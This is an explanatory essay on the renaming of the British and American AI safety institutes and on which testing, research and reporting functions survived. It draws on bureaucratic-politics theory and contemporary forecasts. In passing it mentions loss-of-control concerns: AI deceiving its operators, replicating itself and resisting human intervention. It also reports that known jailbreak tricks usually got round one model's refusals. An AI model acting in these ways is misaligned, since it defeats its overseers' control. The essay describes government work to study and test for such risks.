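# How the British and American AI safety institutes were renamed, and which of their functions survived

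## What the two institutes were created to do

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and study the harm such models could do. Both date from November 2023. The British body was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and kept its initials (UK AISI) when its name changed. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

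An institute's name and its work can change independently. Judging what changed therefore requires knowing which functions, or kinds of work, each institute took on at the start and how important each one was.

### The Bletchley Park summit

Both institutes were publicly launched at the first global AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, but the idea for each predated the summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the British institute on 26 October, as his science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) described the "transition" of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced that April, into "a more permanent structure". The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on.

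The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed in the science department as policy work, according to the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The British institute therefore began with no duty to promote the industry whose products it tested.

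The American institute also had a domestic origin. In the week of the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that assigned duties to the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) presented the institute as the means of carrying them out. The department announced the institute while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the summit.

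At the summit, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, also agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The agreement is set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair. The tests were to cover national security, safety and societal risks, and to take place before and after release. The British institute's first milestone was to have its evaluations ready in time for the models due in 2024.

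### Inside a department, without a statute

UK AISI started as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and US AISI started as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The title page of the institutes' *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) lists both parent bodies. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, in the same reorganisation in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT (Verdict, *The fall of DSIT*).

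Neither institute had a founding law. The British founding document was a command paper, which ministers lay before Parliament without needing a vote. In July 2024 the new Labour government's science secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill on frontier AI that would put the institute "on a statutory footing" and give it "a permanent remit", which implies that it had neither at the time (Kyle (2024), in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*). The bill would also have made the institute an "arm's length" body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. That has not happened, and the AI Security Institute's official page still describes it as part of a department, now the Cabinet Office.

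Wiggers (2024) warned in *The US AI Safety Institute stands on shaky ground* that US AISI could be dismantled if Congress did not authorise it. A day earlier, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to pass legislation before the end of the session to authorise the institute and make it permanent (ITI and ARI, 2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose models the institute hoped to test. They also asked for funding.

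Congress considered two bills on the institute, neither of which became law. The Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), came from Maria Cantwell and Todd Young and "would formally authorize" the institute at NIST, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. As introduced, it had a section headed "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The House bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would instead have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", as the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) shows. Lawmakers of both parties were thus ready to drop "safety" from the name months before the Trump administration did.

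Neither institute had a statutory basis, so the head of its parent department could rename it or redirect its work without legislative approval. The institutes also had no power over companies. British ministers wrote that theirs was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for decisions to release models, and would never certify a system as safe. Companies would share information with it "on a voluntary basis".

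### The founding mandates

The UK government gave its institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's three core functions were to evaluate advanced systems, drive foundational safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The paper that set out this mission also allowed the institute to "adjust its activities within the scope of its headline mission". Because the mission was so broad, the institute could add or drop a good deal of work without a change to its mandate.

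The paper's glossary defines "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms of every sort from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological, social or economic. It defines "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, disruption and theft. Under these definitions, a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a chemical attack is a safety problem, while a spy who steals the model is a security problem. When Kyle announced the change to "Security" in February 2025, he used the word in a different sense, tying it to national security and protecting citizens from crime. Reading the new name by the glossary's definitions would make the change look far more drastic than it was.

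At launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce said the U.S. AI Safety Institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers environments for testing emerging risks. It would work with outside partners and counterpart institutes abroad. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists two more tasks, mitigating algorithmic discrimination and enabling privacy-preserving AI.

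The American institute released its strategic vision in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarized it in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute argued more broadly that "safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation", a line that supporters quoted to the Senate. The American case for the institute therefore included innovation from early on, as the goal that safety served.

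### Ten functions

Sorted by kind of work, these texts and the record of the institutes' first year yield ten functions.

| Function | The work | UK AISI at the start | US AISI at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Examining a model before its developer releases it to the public | Central; the first task at launch | Central once company agreements gave access in 2024 |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Measuring how far a model would help someone make or use such a weapon | Prominent; a stated testing priority | Biology only, in the joint tests of 2024 |
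| Cyber misuse | Measuring how far a model would help someone attack computer systems | Prominent; a stated testing priority | Prominent in the joint tests, not named at launch |
| Loss of control and alignment | Studying whether a system could act against the intentions of the people responsible for it and resist correction, and how to prevent that | Prominent; a testing priority of its own | Marginal |
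| Testing methods, guidance and standards | Working out how to measure models, and publishing methods for others to follow | Prominent as research; a supporting role in standards | Central; the first item at launch |
| Bias and other societal harms | Studying discrimination, misinformation, manipulation and similar harms | Prominent; a testing priority of its own | Minor; part of the launch mandate, no part in the joint tests |
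| Detection of AI-generated content | Finding ways to authenticate, label or recognise what AI has produced | None | Prominent at launch |
| Public reporting | Publishing test results and research | Prominent, with exceptions for security | Present in practice |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Sharing methods and results, and testing models together | Prominent | Prominent |
| Consultation with outside groups | Taking advice from universities, companies and civil society | Prominent | Prominent |

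Some of these entries are judgement calls, and loss of control is the hardest. The British paper listed the abilities to look for: deceiving human operators, replicating without human help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. It added that testers might track whether AI systems could be used to build more powerful ones. US AISI tested something close to that last ability in 2024, when it measured how well models could improve other machine-learning models. But its published rationale was that such a model "could be deployed to help develop or augment other software", and it did not mention humans losing control. The same experiment can serve either purpose, so an institute could stop mentioning loss of control in public and still run the test.

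The boundary around societal harms is also blurred. In the British paper, this priority covered privacy harms, psychological effects, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, manipulation and persuasion, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. But the paper also listed "human persuasion" and "large-scale disinformation campaigns" under dual-use capabilities, alongside cyber crime and weapons. Work on persuasion could therefore fall under either heading, while work on bias fell only under societal harms. At the launch, the government said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of humanity losing control of AI completely (UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

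Only the American institute was assigned to detect AI-generated content. British ministers wrote that they feared realistic fakes would erode public trust, but they gave their institute no work on detecting them. The American institute inherited the task with the Commerce Department's duties under the Biden order. It also inherited a background in standards from NIST, which had been producing measurement science and technical standards for more than 120 years. UK AISI was a young research team and promised only to support "greater standardisation" in testing.

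Both institutes quickly built outside ties. The American side created a consortium of companies, universities and other groups that had about 280 members a year after the Biden order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. UK AISI kept the Taskforce's External Advisory Board, and its founding paper suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. The British institute also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

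### Money and people

Britain had put £100 million into the Taskforce, an amount that ministers described as more than any other country was providing for AI safety. They promised to maintain the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level to the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed that much public money. The institute also got priority use of the national AI computing network, then expanding at a cost of £300 million. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to direct research on societal impacts.

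US AISI had no comparable promise. Congress funds NIST year by year, and in October 2024 Wiggers wrote that the institute had a budget, a director and a partnership with its British counterpart, but no assurance that any of it would last. The director was Elizabeth Kelly, who came from the Biden White House and had helped design and carry out the executive order. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced her appointment, the president's economic adviser, Lael Brainard, welcomed the prospect that she would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI". The British institute kept its chair when the government changed in 2024, but the White House had publicly tied the American director to one president's programme.

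### The agreements and joint tests of 2024

Testing a model before release requires access from its developer. In Britain the leading companies had promised the Taskforce "priority access", and the government said it would seek the same for the institute, which had begun pre-deployment tests by early 2024. The American arrangement was more formal. On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it would receive major new models before and after public release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). They would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to give the companies feedback together with UK AISI. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have withdrawn.

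The first joint test appeared that November. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two institutes reported on biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They ran separate tests and compared the model with a few earlier ones. In December they did the same for a reasoning model from OpenAI, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but did not report on safeguards. Each score below is listed next to the best comparison model's score in the same test.

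| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improvement of a machine-learning model, where 100% is the human best | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
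| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got different cyber results for o1. It beat every comparison model on the American challenges and solved three cryptography problems that none of the others could, but it scored ten points below the best of them on the British tasks. The British set was partly private, and o1 had trouble using software tools in both institutes' tests, so the scores do not settle how dangerous the model was. Both institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that small gaps could be noise. The safeguard results for Claude were less ambiguous, as both institutes found that known tricks for getting round the model's refusals usually worked.

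Public reporting was limited even then. All the published biology findings came from the American side because UK AISI was, in the words of both reports, "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". American testers got help on biology from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, and on cyber from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. US AISI was therefore working with the national security agencies while Biden was still in office. A third exercise, with Singapore's institute, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. It used three standard benchmarks, some of which the participants knew were already too easy to tell models apart. NIST said the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly.

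None of these published exercises measured bias, discrimination or effects on democracy, although the founding paper had given such harms the same standing as misuse and loss of control. By February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute's website described its model evaluations as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. It mentioned "societal resilience" separately, as a field the institute was "also" researching.

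## What theories of bureaucracy and political control predict

Political scientists have two broad accounts of which work survives when elected leaders want something new from a body like these institutes. Organisational-interest theory is the view that agencies keep the work that fits their staff's skills, sense of mission and independence, and shed the rest. Political-control theory is the view that elected leaders shape what agencies do through appointments, money, structure and control over what agencies publish. The scholars behind both views mostly studied twentieth-century American agencies. Using either theory to make predictions about the AI institutes also requires facts about who worked there and what the leaders of the day wanted.

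### Organisational interest

The central idea is organisational essence, which Morton Halperin described in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, a study of how American departments bargain over foreign policy. An agency's essence is its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. For the pilots who ran the US Air Force, the essence was flying combat aircraft, and carrying the Army's troops mattered much less. Halperin argued that officials fight hardest for whatever they regard as essence, are often indifferent to their other duties, and will sometimes try to push a duty out of the agency if it grows large enough to compete for money and people.

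James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) pays more attention to the people below the top. Wilson distinguished operators, who do an agency's basic work and form its culture by doing it, from the managers who shield them and the executives above. Executives guard the agency's turf and autonomy and look for political support, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012). Wilson said an agency has a sense of mission when its operators and managers share and approve of one idea of its central task. Executives tend to want autonomy more than size, so they sometimes refuse new work; one of Wilson's examples is J. Edgar Hoover's reluctance to let the FBI police the drug trade. He advised executives who want autonomy to look for tasks that nobody else performs, avoid tasks that are far from the mission or likely to make enemies, and be wary of joint ventures.

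Daniel Carpenter argued that politicians sometimes defer to agencies because of the agencies' reputations. He developed this argument in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), which covers departments such as the Post Office and Agriculture in the decades around 1900, and in a later history of the Food and Drug Administration. If scientists, companies and legislators all believe that an agency does something valuable that nobody else can do, a politician who overrules it suffers politically. Officials therefore have a reason to protect the work that those groups can see.

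Scholars disagree about what autonomy is. Some of the literature that Caughey et al. (2019) review defines it as the ability to make policy that other political actors will not limit or overrule. Their own approach starts from distinct, coherent goals and the capacity to achieve them. The AI institutes had almost no protection against being overruled by a minister or secretary, but they had distinct goals and rare technical skills.

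Governments also set up both AI institutes around an idea. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, argued that insulation from other bureaucracies helps such "missionary" institutions survive but leaves them less able to thrive. Both institutes sat inside larger departments with older purposes, so on Drezner's reasoning their founding idea was at risk even if the offices stayed open.

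The dominant group at US AISI was mainly concerned with public safety and national security. The institute had about 30 employees in January 2025, including computer scientists and cybersecurity experts from places such as Stanford and MIT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute's leadership team, it gave Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, the job of testing frontier models for capabilities of national security concern. In March 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the staff were mostly people worried about catastrophic risk rather than specialists in "tech ethics" (*On the US AI Safety Institute*). The group's essence therefore included work on weapons, cyber attack and loss of control, but not on bias.

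NIST, the parent agency, had a different and much older essence. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and took its present name in 1988. Besides weights and measures, its staff have worked on speech recognition since the 1990s and on bias in facial recognition for decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Measuring bias would therefore count as normal business for NIST but as a side issue for the institute. The prediction depends on which organisation one looks at, and the theory does not settle that. Britain has a similar complication, because UK AISI had hired a director of research on societal impacts, who had a professional interest in continuing that work.

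### Political control

Terry Moe's 1985 essay on the politicised presidency starts from the premise that the public holds a president responsible for the whole government, including agencies whose career staff may not respond to his wishes. As David Lewis (2009) summarises the argument, such a president cares less about effectiveness than about having staff who respond to his political needs. He inherits most institutions and cannot rebuild them, but he can centralise, by moving decisions into the White House, or politicise, by placing loyal appointees in agencies and manipulating civil service rules.

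Scholars have mostly studied centralisation and politicisation informally or in isolation, according to *A theory of presidential centralization with politicization* (2025). Centralisation would move decisions about AI to the White House and leave US AISI with little to do, while politicisation would keep the institute working under a new director with new instructions.

Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators can control an agency by fixing its procedures in advance, since they cannot watch every decision it makes and punishing it afterwards takes time and resources. These procedures determine who must receive notice, whose evidence officials must consider and who carries the burden of proof. Such rules "stack the deck" for the groups that legislators favour. The evidence is mixed.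 *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* studied a reform of how Medicare pays doctors and found that the agency in charge responded more to the physicians who expected to lose money than to the intended beneficiaries, the reverse of what deck-stacking implies.

The AI institutes made no binding rules, so they had hardly any procedures that a new leader could change to favour some groups over others. The closest equivalent was the list of outsiders they consulted, in the American consortium and on the British advisory board, and a leader who wanted to favour certain groups would start by changing that list.

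Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) also examines which agencies survive. Among American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, those with more insulation from presidents lasted longer. An agency that Congress has established by law, with fixed terms for its leaders, is hard to abolish. US AISI had neither protection, and a president of the other party had just won an election. However, not every appointment reflects a plan. Lewis's *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2009) argues that patronage drives decisions to politicise, and that politicising can make the bureaucracy harder for a president to control.

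Political-control theory yields predictions only once the leader's goals are specified. Trump had given many indications of his before he took office. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024) noted that the Republican platform called Biden's AI order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it. The same analysis expected a race against China and a campaign against "woke AI". By February 2025, innovation, national security and competition were driving White House thinking on AI, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

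British ministers also wanted growth, but they had promised their institute a statutory footing only seven months before they renamed it, so the theories predict a milder change in London. That prediction is also less certain, because Moe and Lewis wrote about presidents who share power with a separately elected Congress, while a British minister normally belongs to the party that controls the Commons. Wilson thought this contrast important enough to write a chapter on parliamentary democracies, particularly Britain, as Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* recounts.

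### Conversion, layering, drift and the appeal to security

In 2025, both institutes underwent mission reinterpretation, in which people change what they take an organisation's purpose to cover without abolishing the organisation or passing a new law. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), provided terms for describing this kind of gradual change.

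In conversion, people keep an institution but turn it to a new purpose. An institute has undergone conversion if it once tested models to warn the public and now runs the same tests to help companies sell those models abroad. In layering, people add new rules or tasks beside the old ones, which remain but may matter less. In drift, people leave the rules alone while circumstances change, so the same rules have different effects. A mandate written for chatbots would drift if nobody revised it once models could work unsupervised for days. In the fourth type, displacement, new rules replace the old ones.

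Mahoney and Thelen also argue that the likely type of change depends on whether opponents can block it and how much discretion officials have in interpreting the rules. Conversion is likely where opponents are weak and discretion is wide, and displacement where opponents are weak and rules are tight. Where opponents can block a change, wide discretion favours drift and tight rules favour layering. Both institutes had vague mandates and no statute for a legislature to defend, which points to conversion. However, this prediction covers only the manner of change and doesn't identify which of the ten functions would survive. An institute undergoing conversion could keep its alignment researchers or let them go.

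Securitisation, the claim that calling an issue security wins it priority, comes closer. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as an existential threat to something people value and the audience accepts this. The speaker can then justify exceptional measures outside ordinary politics. The change from "AI Safety" to "AI Security" looks like an easy example, but the theory doesn't predict which issues will receive the label. Kyle applied it to crime as well as national security. Another minister could have applied it to loss of control, which fits the word "existential" better than fraud does.

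### A rule that needs no theory

A simpler alternative to these theories is the rule that governments keep whatever can be called national security and drop the rest. If this rule predicts the outcomes as well as the theories do, their extra complexity is not justified.

The word "can" is the rule's weak point. A determined official could describe deepfakes as a foreign threat to elections, or standards as a weapon against China, and the rule would then predict that everything survives. It needs a restriction based on evidence from before the renamings. One reasonable choice is to count a function as national security only if a security agency helped an institute with it in 2024. American security agencies helped with the cyber and biology tests, so those functions qualify, as does pre-deployment testing, through which the agencies gave their help. On this strict reading, the other functions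 do not qualify. Britain's published record lists no such agencies, so the American list has to stand in for both countries.

### Predictions for the ten functions

In the table, "kept" means the institute continues the work with the same aim and reports it openly enough for outsiders to notice. "Changed" means the work continues with a different aim, audience or participants. "Dropped" means the institute stops doing it.

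| Function | Organisational interest | Political control | Baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Kept: it uses the staff's scarcest skills and few others can do it | Kept: it is voluntary, and it tells leaders what new models can do | Kept |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Kept: central to a staff worried about catastrophe | Kept: leaders want warning of new weapons | Kept |
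| Cyber misuse | Kept: the staff include security experts | Kept: it serves competition with foreign rivals | Kept |
| Loss of control and alignment | Kept: a cause that staff care about | Dropped: leaders connect it with slowing the industry down | Dropped |
| Testing methods, guidance and standards | Kept: the essence of NIST, and a source of scientific standing in Britain | Changed: guidance that helps companies replaces guidance that restrains them | Dropped |
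| Bias and other societal harms | Dropped: far from the testers' skills and likely to make enemies | Dropped: opponents call it censorship or "woke AI" | Dropped |
| Detection of AI-generated content | Dropped: NIST's older laboratories can do it | Dropped: it came from the Biden order | Dropped |
| Public reporting | Kept: reputation depends on results that outsiders can see | Changed: leaders influence which results appear | Dropped |
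| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Kept: it brings shared methods and standing among peers | Changed: leaders use it to press national interests | Dropped |
| Consultation with outside groups | Kept: outside allies defend the institute | Changed: favoured groups gain seats and critics lose them | Dropped |

Both theories and the baseline rule make the same predictions for pre-deployment testing, chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse, bias and content detection, so the outcomes for those functions cannot favour one account over another. These functions also make headlines, since commentators tend to ask whether the tests continued and whether the bias work ended.

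The theories are hardest to tell apart on bias. If the institute's bias work ends, the reason could be that its scientists never cared about it or that the president disliked it, and Ball's writing supports both explanations. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, from November 2024, he argued that the Biden administration had put so many causes under "AI safety" that it had turned many Republicans against the whole field. In March he added that the institute's staff had other priorities. Only the survival of the bias work would be informative, because it would count against every theory. The published joint tests of 2024 left bias out while Biden was still president, which is slight evidence that the staff's interests had some effect before any hostile politician took power.

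Loss of control and public reporting are the two functions that best separate the theories.

The two theories disagree about whether work on loss of control would survive. The standards, foreign cooperation and consultation rows are weaker tests because most work changes somewhat in two years, which makes a prediction of "changed" easier to meet. Wilson's advice about joint ventures gives a reason to change the organisational column's prediction for foreign cooperation from "kept" to "dropped".

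Public reporting is a good test for a different reason, because scientists and politicians want different things from it. A scientist's standing depends on publishing, and so does an institute's reputation with the audiences that Carpenter described. Publication can hurt a political leader if a report embarrasses a favoured company or makes a new model look frightening. Withholding findings is, by itself, little evidence of political control, because UK AISI withheld its biology findings in 2024 under no apparent political pressure, and the institutes must protect companies' secrets. A pattern in which publication depends on whom a result embarrasses, regardless of how dangerous its details are, would point to political control.

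### Loss of control, worked through

In 2024 loss of control was a separate testing priority in Britain and marginal in America. Theories of organisational interest predict that work on it would be kept. Ball's description of the American staff fits people who would care about this risk, and Christiano had made his name in alignment research. On Halperin's reasoning, such people would fight for the work, and on Carpenter's, they would gain standing among AI scientists by doing it.

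Wilson argues that executives who want autonomy avoid hostile constituencies, and by early 2025 "AI safety" had some in Washington. An agency could avoid that hostility by running the same experiments and describing them differently. In 2024 US AISI had already justified its test of machine-learning skill by what a model could do for software development. Organisational-interest theory therefore predicts that the work survives, perhaps under another label. A mission statement that omits loss of control would not refute this prediction. Job advertisements, research papers and the content of the tests would be better evidence.

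Under theories of political control, whether a function survives depends on what the leader thinks of its subject. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios reported. These theories predict that a leader with that view will appoint a like-minded director and move the money elsewhere. The scientists will then leave, and the experiments will stop as the safety vocabulary disappears. The prediction is therefore "dropped" for the United States and, less strongly, for Britain, where ministers had promised a law on frontier AI. The baseline rule also gives "dropped" for both countries, since no security agency is on record as helping with this work in 2024.

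If Britain kept its work on loss of control and America dropped its own, both theories could explain the difference. Under political control, the cause would be the difference in leaders. Under organisational interest, it would be that the British institute had built a large programme and the American one had barely begun. An observer in 2024 would probably have thought this outcome the most likely. The theories would be easier to tell apart if American work on loss of control grew without encouragement from political leaders, or if British work shrank although its researchers wanted to continue.

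### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who derives these predictions in October 2026 already knows how the renamings turned out. The books are old, but applying them involves many choices, such as whether to treat the institute or NIST as the organisation, whose wishes count as the leader's, and which of Wilson's rules to stress. Someone who knows the outcome can unintentionally make the choices that predict it.

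The American entry for loss of control, for example, depends on Vance's speech of February 2025. Two months earlier, a careful analyst might have looked instead to Elon Musk, who had campaigned for Trump and had long warned of catastrophic AI, and the same theory would have predicted "kept". The table tries to use only facts from before the June renaming, which reduces the effect of hindsight but does not remove it. Forecasts published at the time are a better check, because the forecasters could not know the outcome.

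### What forecasters said between November 2024 and June 2025

Several commentators expected the American institute to close. Three days after the election, Adam Aft, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, listed it among the parts of Biden's order most likely to be scrapped (Goldman, *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?*, 2024). The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) warned that repeal of the order "could disrupt or even eliminate" the pre-deployment testing. In February, after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for". These forecasts fit Lewis's work on agency survival, since the institute was young, had no law of its own, and faced a new president from the other party. Ball noted that virtually all of its staff were also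 still in their probationary period, when the government can easily dismiss employees.

Others expected the American institute to last. The Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for U.S. AI Policy?*, published in December 2024, judged that its position "appears secure" because it had strategic value and support in both parties. The commentary argued that if Americans did not evaluate American models, institutes in Britain, the European Union or Singapore would do it for them. It also thought that the international network of institutes might remain functional. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Bloomberg Government that NIST might be one of the more efficient providers of such technical services. But Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the committee that oversees NIST, was a vocal critic of the Biden order. The expectation that the institute would last is closer to Carpenter's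 account, in which outside admirers make an agency risky for politicians to attack.

The more useful forecasts were about particular kinds of work. R Street expected the administration to keep cybersecurity guidelines and some national security recommendations from the Biden order, and to push back on "woke AI". It also raised the possibility that the White House would take decisions on AI back from the Commerce Department, which is centralisation in Moe's sense. The Center for AI Policy expected a radical cut in efforts to define best practice for the industry, and expected national security and China to become central themes. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, written after the order was repealed in January, Americans for Responsible Innovation thought that finished documents would probably survive and that continuing programmes and guidelines were more vulnerable.

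Forecasts leaned against the table's political-control prediction that work on loss of control would be dropped. Adam Thierer of R Street told Goldman that Trump might let Musk choose the institute's leaders, and that Musk could pick people who feared AI as a long-term risk to humanity. Haven's *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (2024) advised the international network to emphasise existential risk and weapons, and to play down bias and fairness, if it wanted to keep American support. Ball saw an opportunity for focused work on major risks under Republicans, but said he was not making a prediction. All three applied something like political-control theory to the information available in late 2024, and none concluded that the work would be dropped, so the table's entry seems less clearly a deduction from that theory.

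None of these writers forecast what would happen to the institute's public reporting, the other good test of the theories, and they said little about who would still be included in its consultations. Their successful forecasts on bias and national security also show little skill, because they mostly matched each other, both theories and the baseline rule.

Some contributors were trying to influence the outcome. In a March 2025 essay, Ball argued for preserving the institute and increasing its funding because replacing its ability to evaluate models would be more trouble than keeping it. He then spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. His essay is better read as evidence of what some people close to the administration wanted than as an outsider's forecast. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays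 a vital role* also recommended continuing the scientific and technical work, focused on specific, realistic risks to national security and public safety. Its proposed scope was close to the baseline rule.

A few people forecast a change of name, including Robert Cousineau, a user of the online forum LessWrong. He first bet that the institute would close, then sold his shares at a modest profit when he found that it was less directly tied to Biden's order than he had thought. He came to expect, without much confidence, that Trump would "reorganize and rebrand" it, with more emphasis on national AI progress and military uses. His forecast is close to conversion, though he had no theory to defend. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would soon be renamed. An early draft of the press release gave the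 body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement. Days later, the Commerce Department announced a name without "safety" in it, although guidance, testing and evaluation were to continue, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported.

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, had two markets on whether the US institute would survive, and they resolved in opposite ways after the June renaming. *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* resolved to "yes" on the grounds that a new body had replaced the institute and the institute's director had left. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* asked whether anyone would announce a closure during 2025. It resolved to "no" because a moderator judged the change a restructuring of the same organisation. In a copy of the second market made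 after the renaming, traders were still at 48%.

The traders disagreed about what an institution is. One compared the new center to a boat made from the parts of a car, which is no longer a car even though the parts are still in use. Another thought the center was doing basically the same safety work, since its published tasks included guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In the market that resolved to "yes", one participant with a say in the verdict cared mainly about whether the body Christiano had helped to lead still worked on existential risk from AI, and did not know whether the verdict should stand.

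## The British renaming of February 2025, and the work on bias, society and crime

Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Labour had been in power, with Kyle as science secretary, since July 2024, so no election or reshuffle explains the date. The American renaming, by contrast, followed the arrival of a president from the other party.

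### The announcement, the letter and the statement

In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. UK AISI would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

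Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament twice. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that UK AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and said that other parts of his department were dealing with them. In a written statement dated the same day, Kyle (2025) switched to the present tense, telling MPs that the team's work "does not centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". This made the renaming look like the correction of a misleading name rather than the cut to the team's work that the press release had suggested.

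Both parliamentary texts include an instruction, absent from the press release, for UK AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the statement, Kyle praised American companies for leading the way on security risks, then said that Britain had to scrutinise all models whatever their country of origin.

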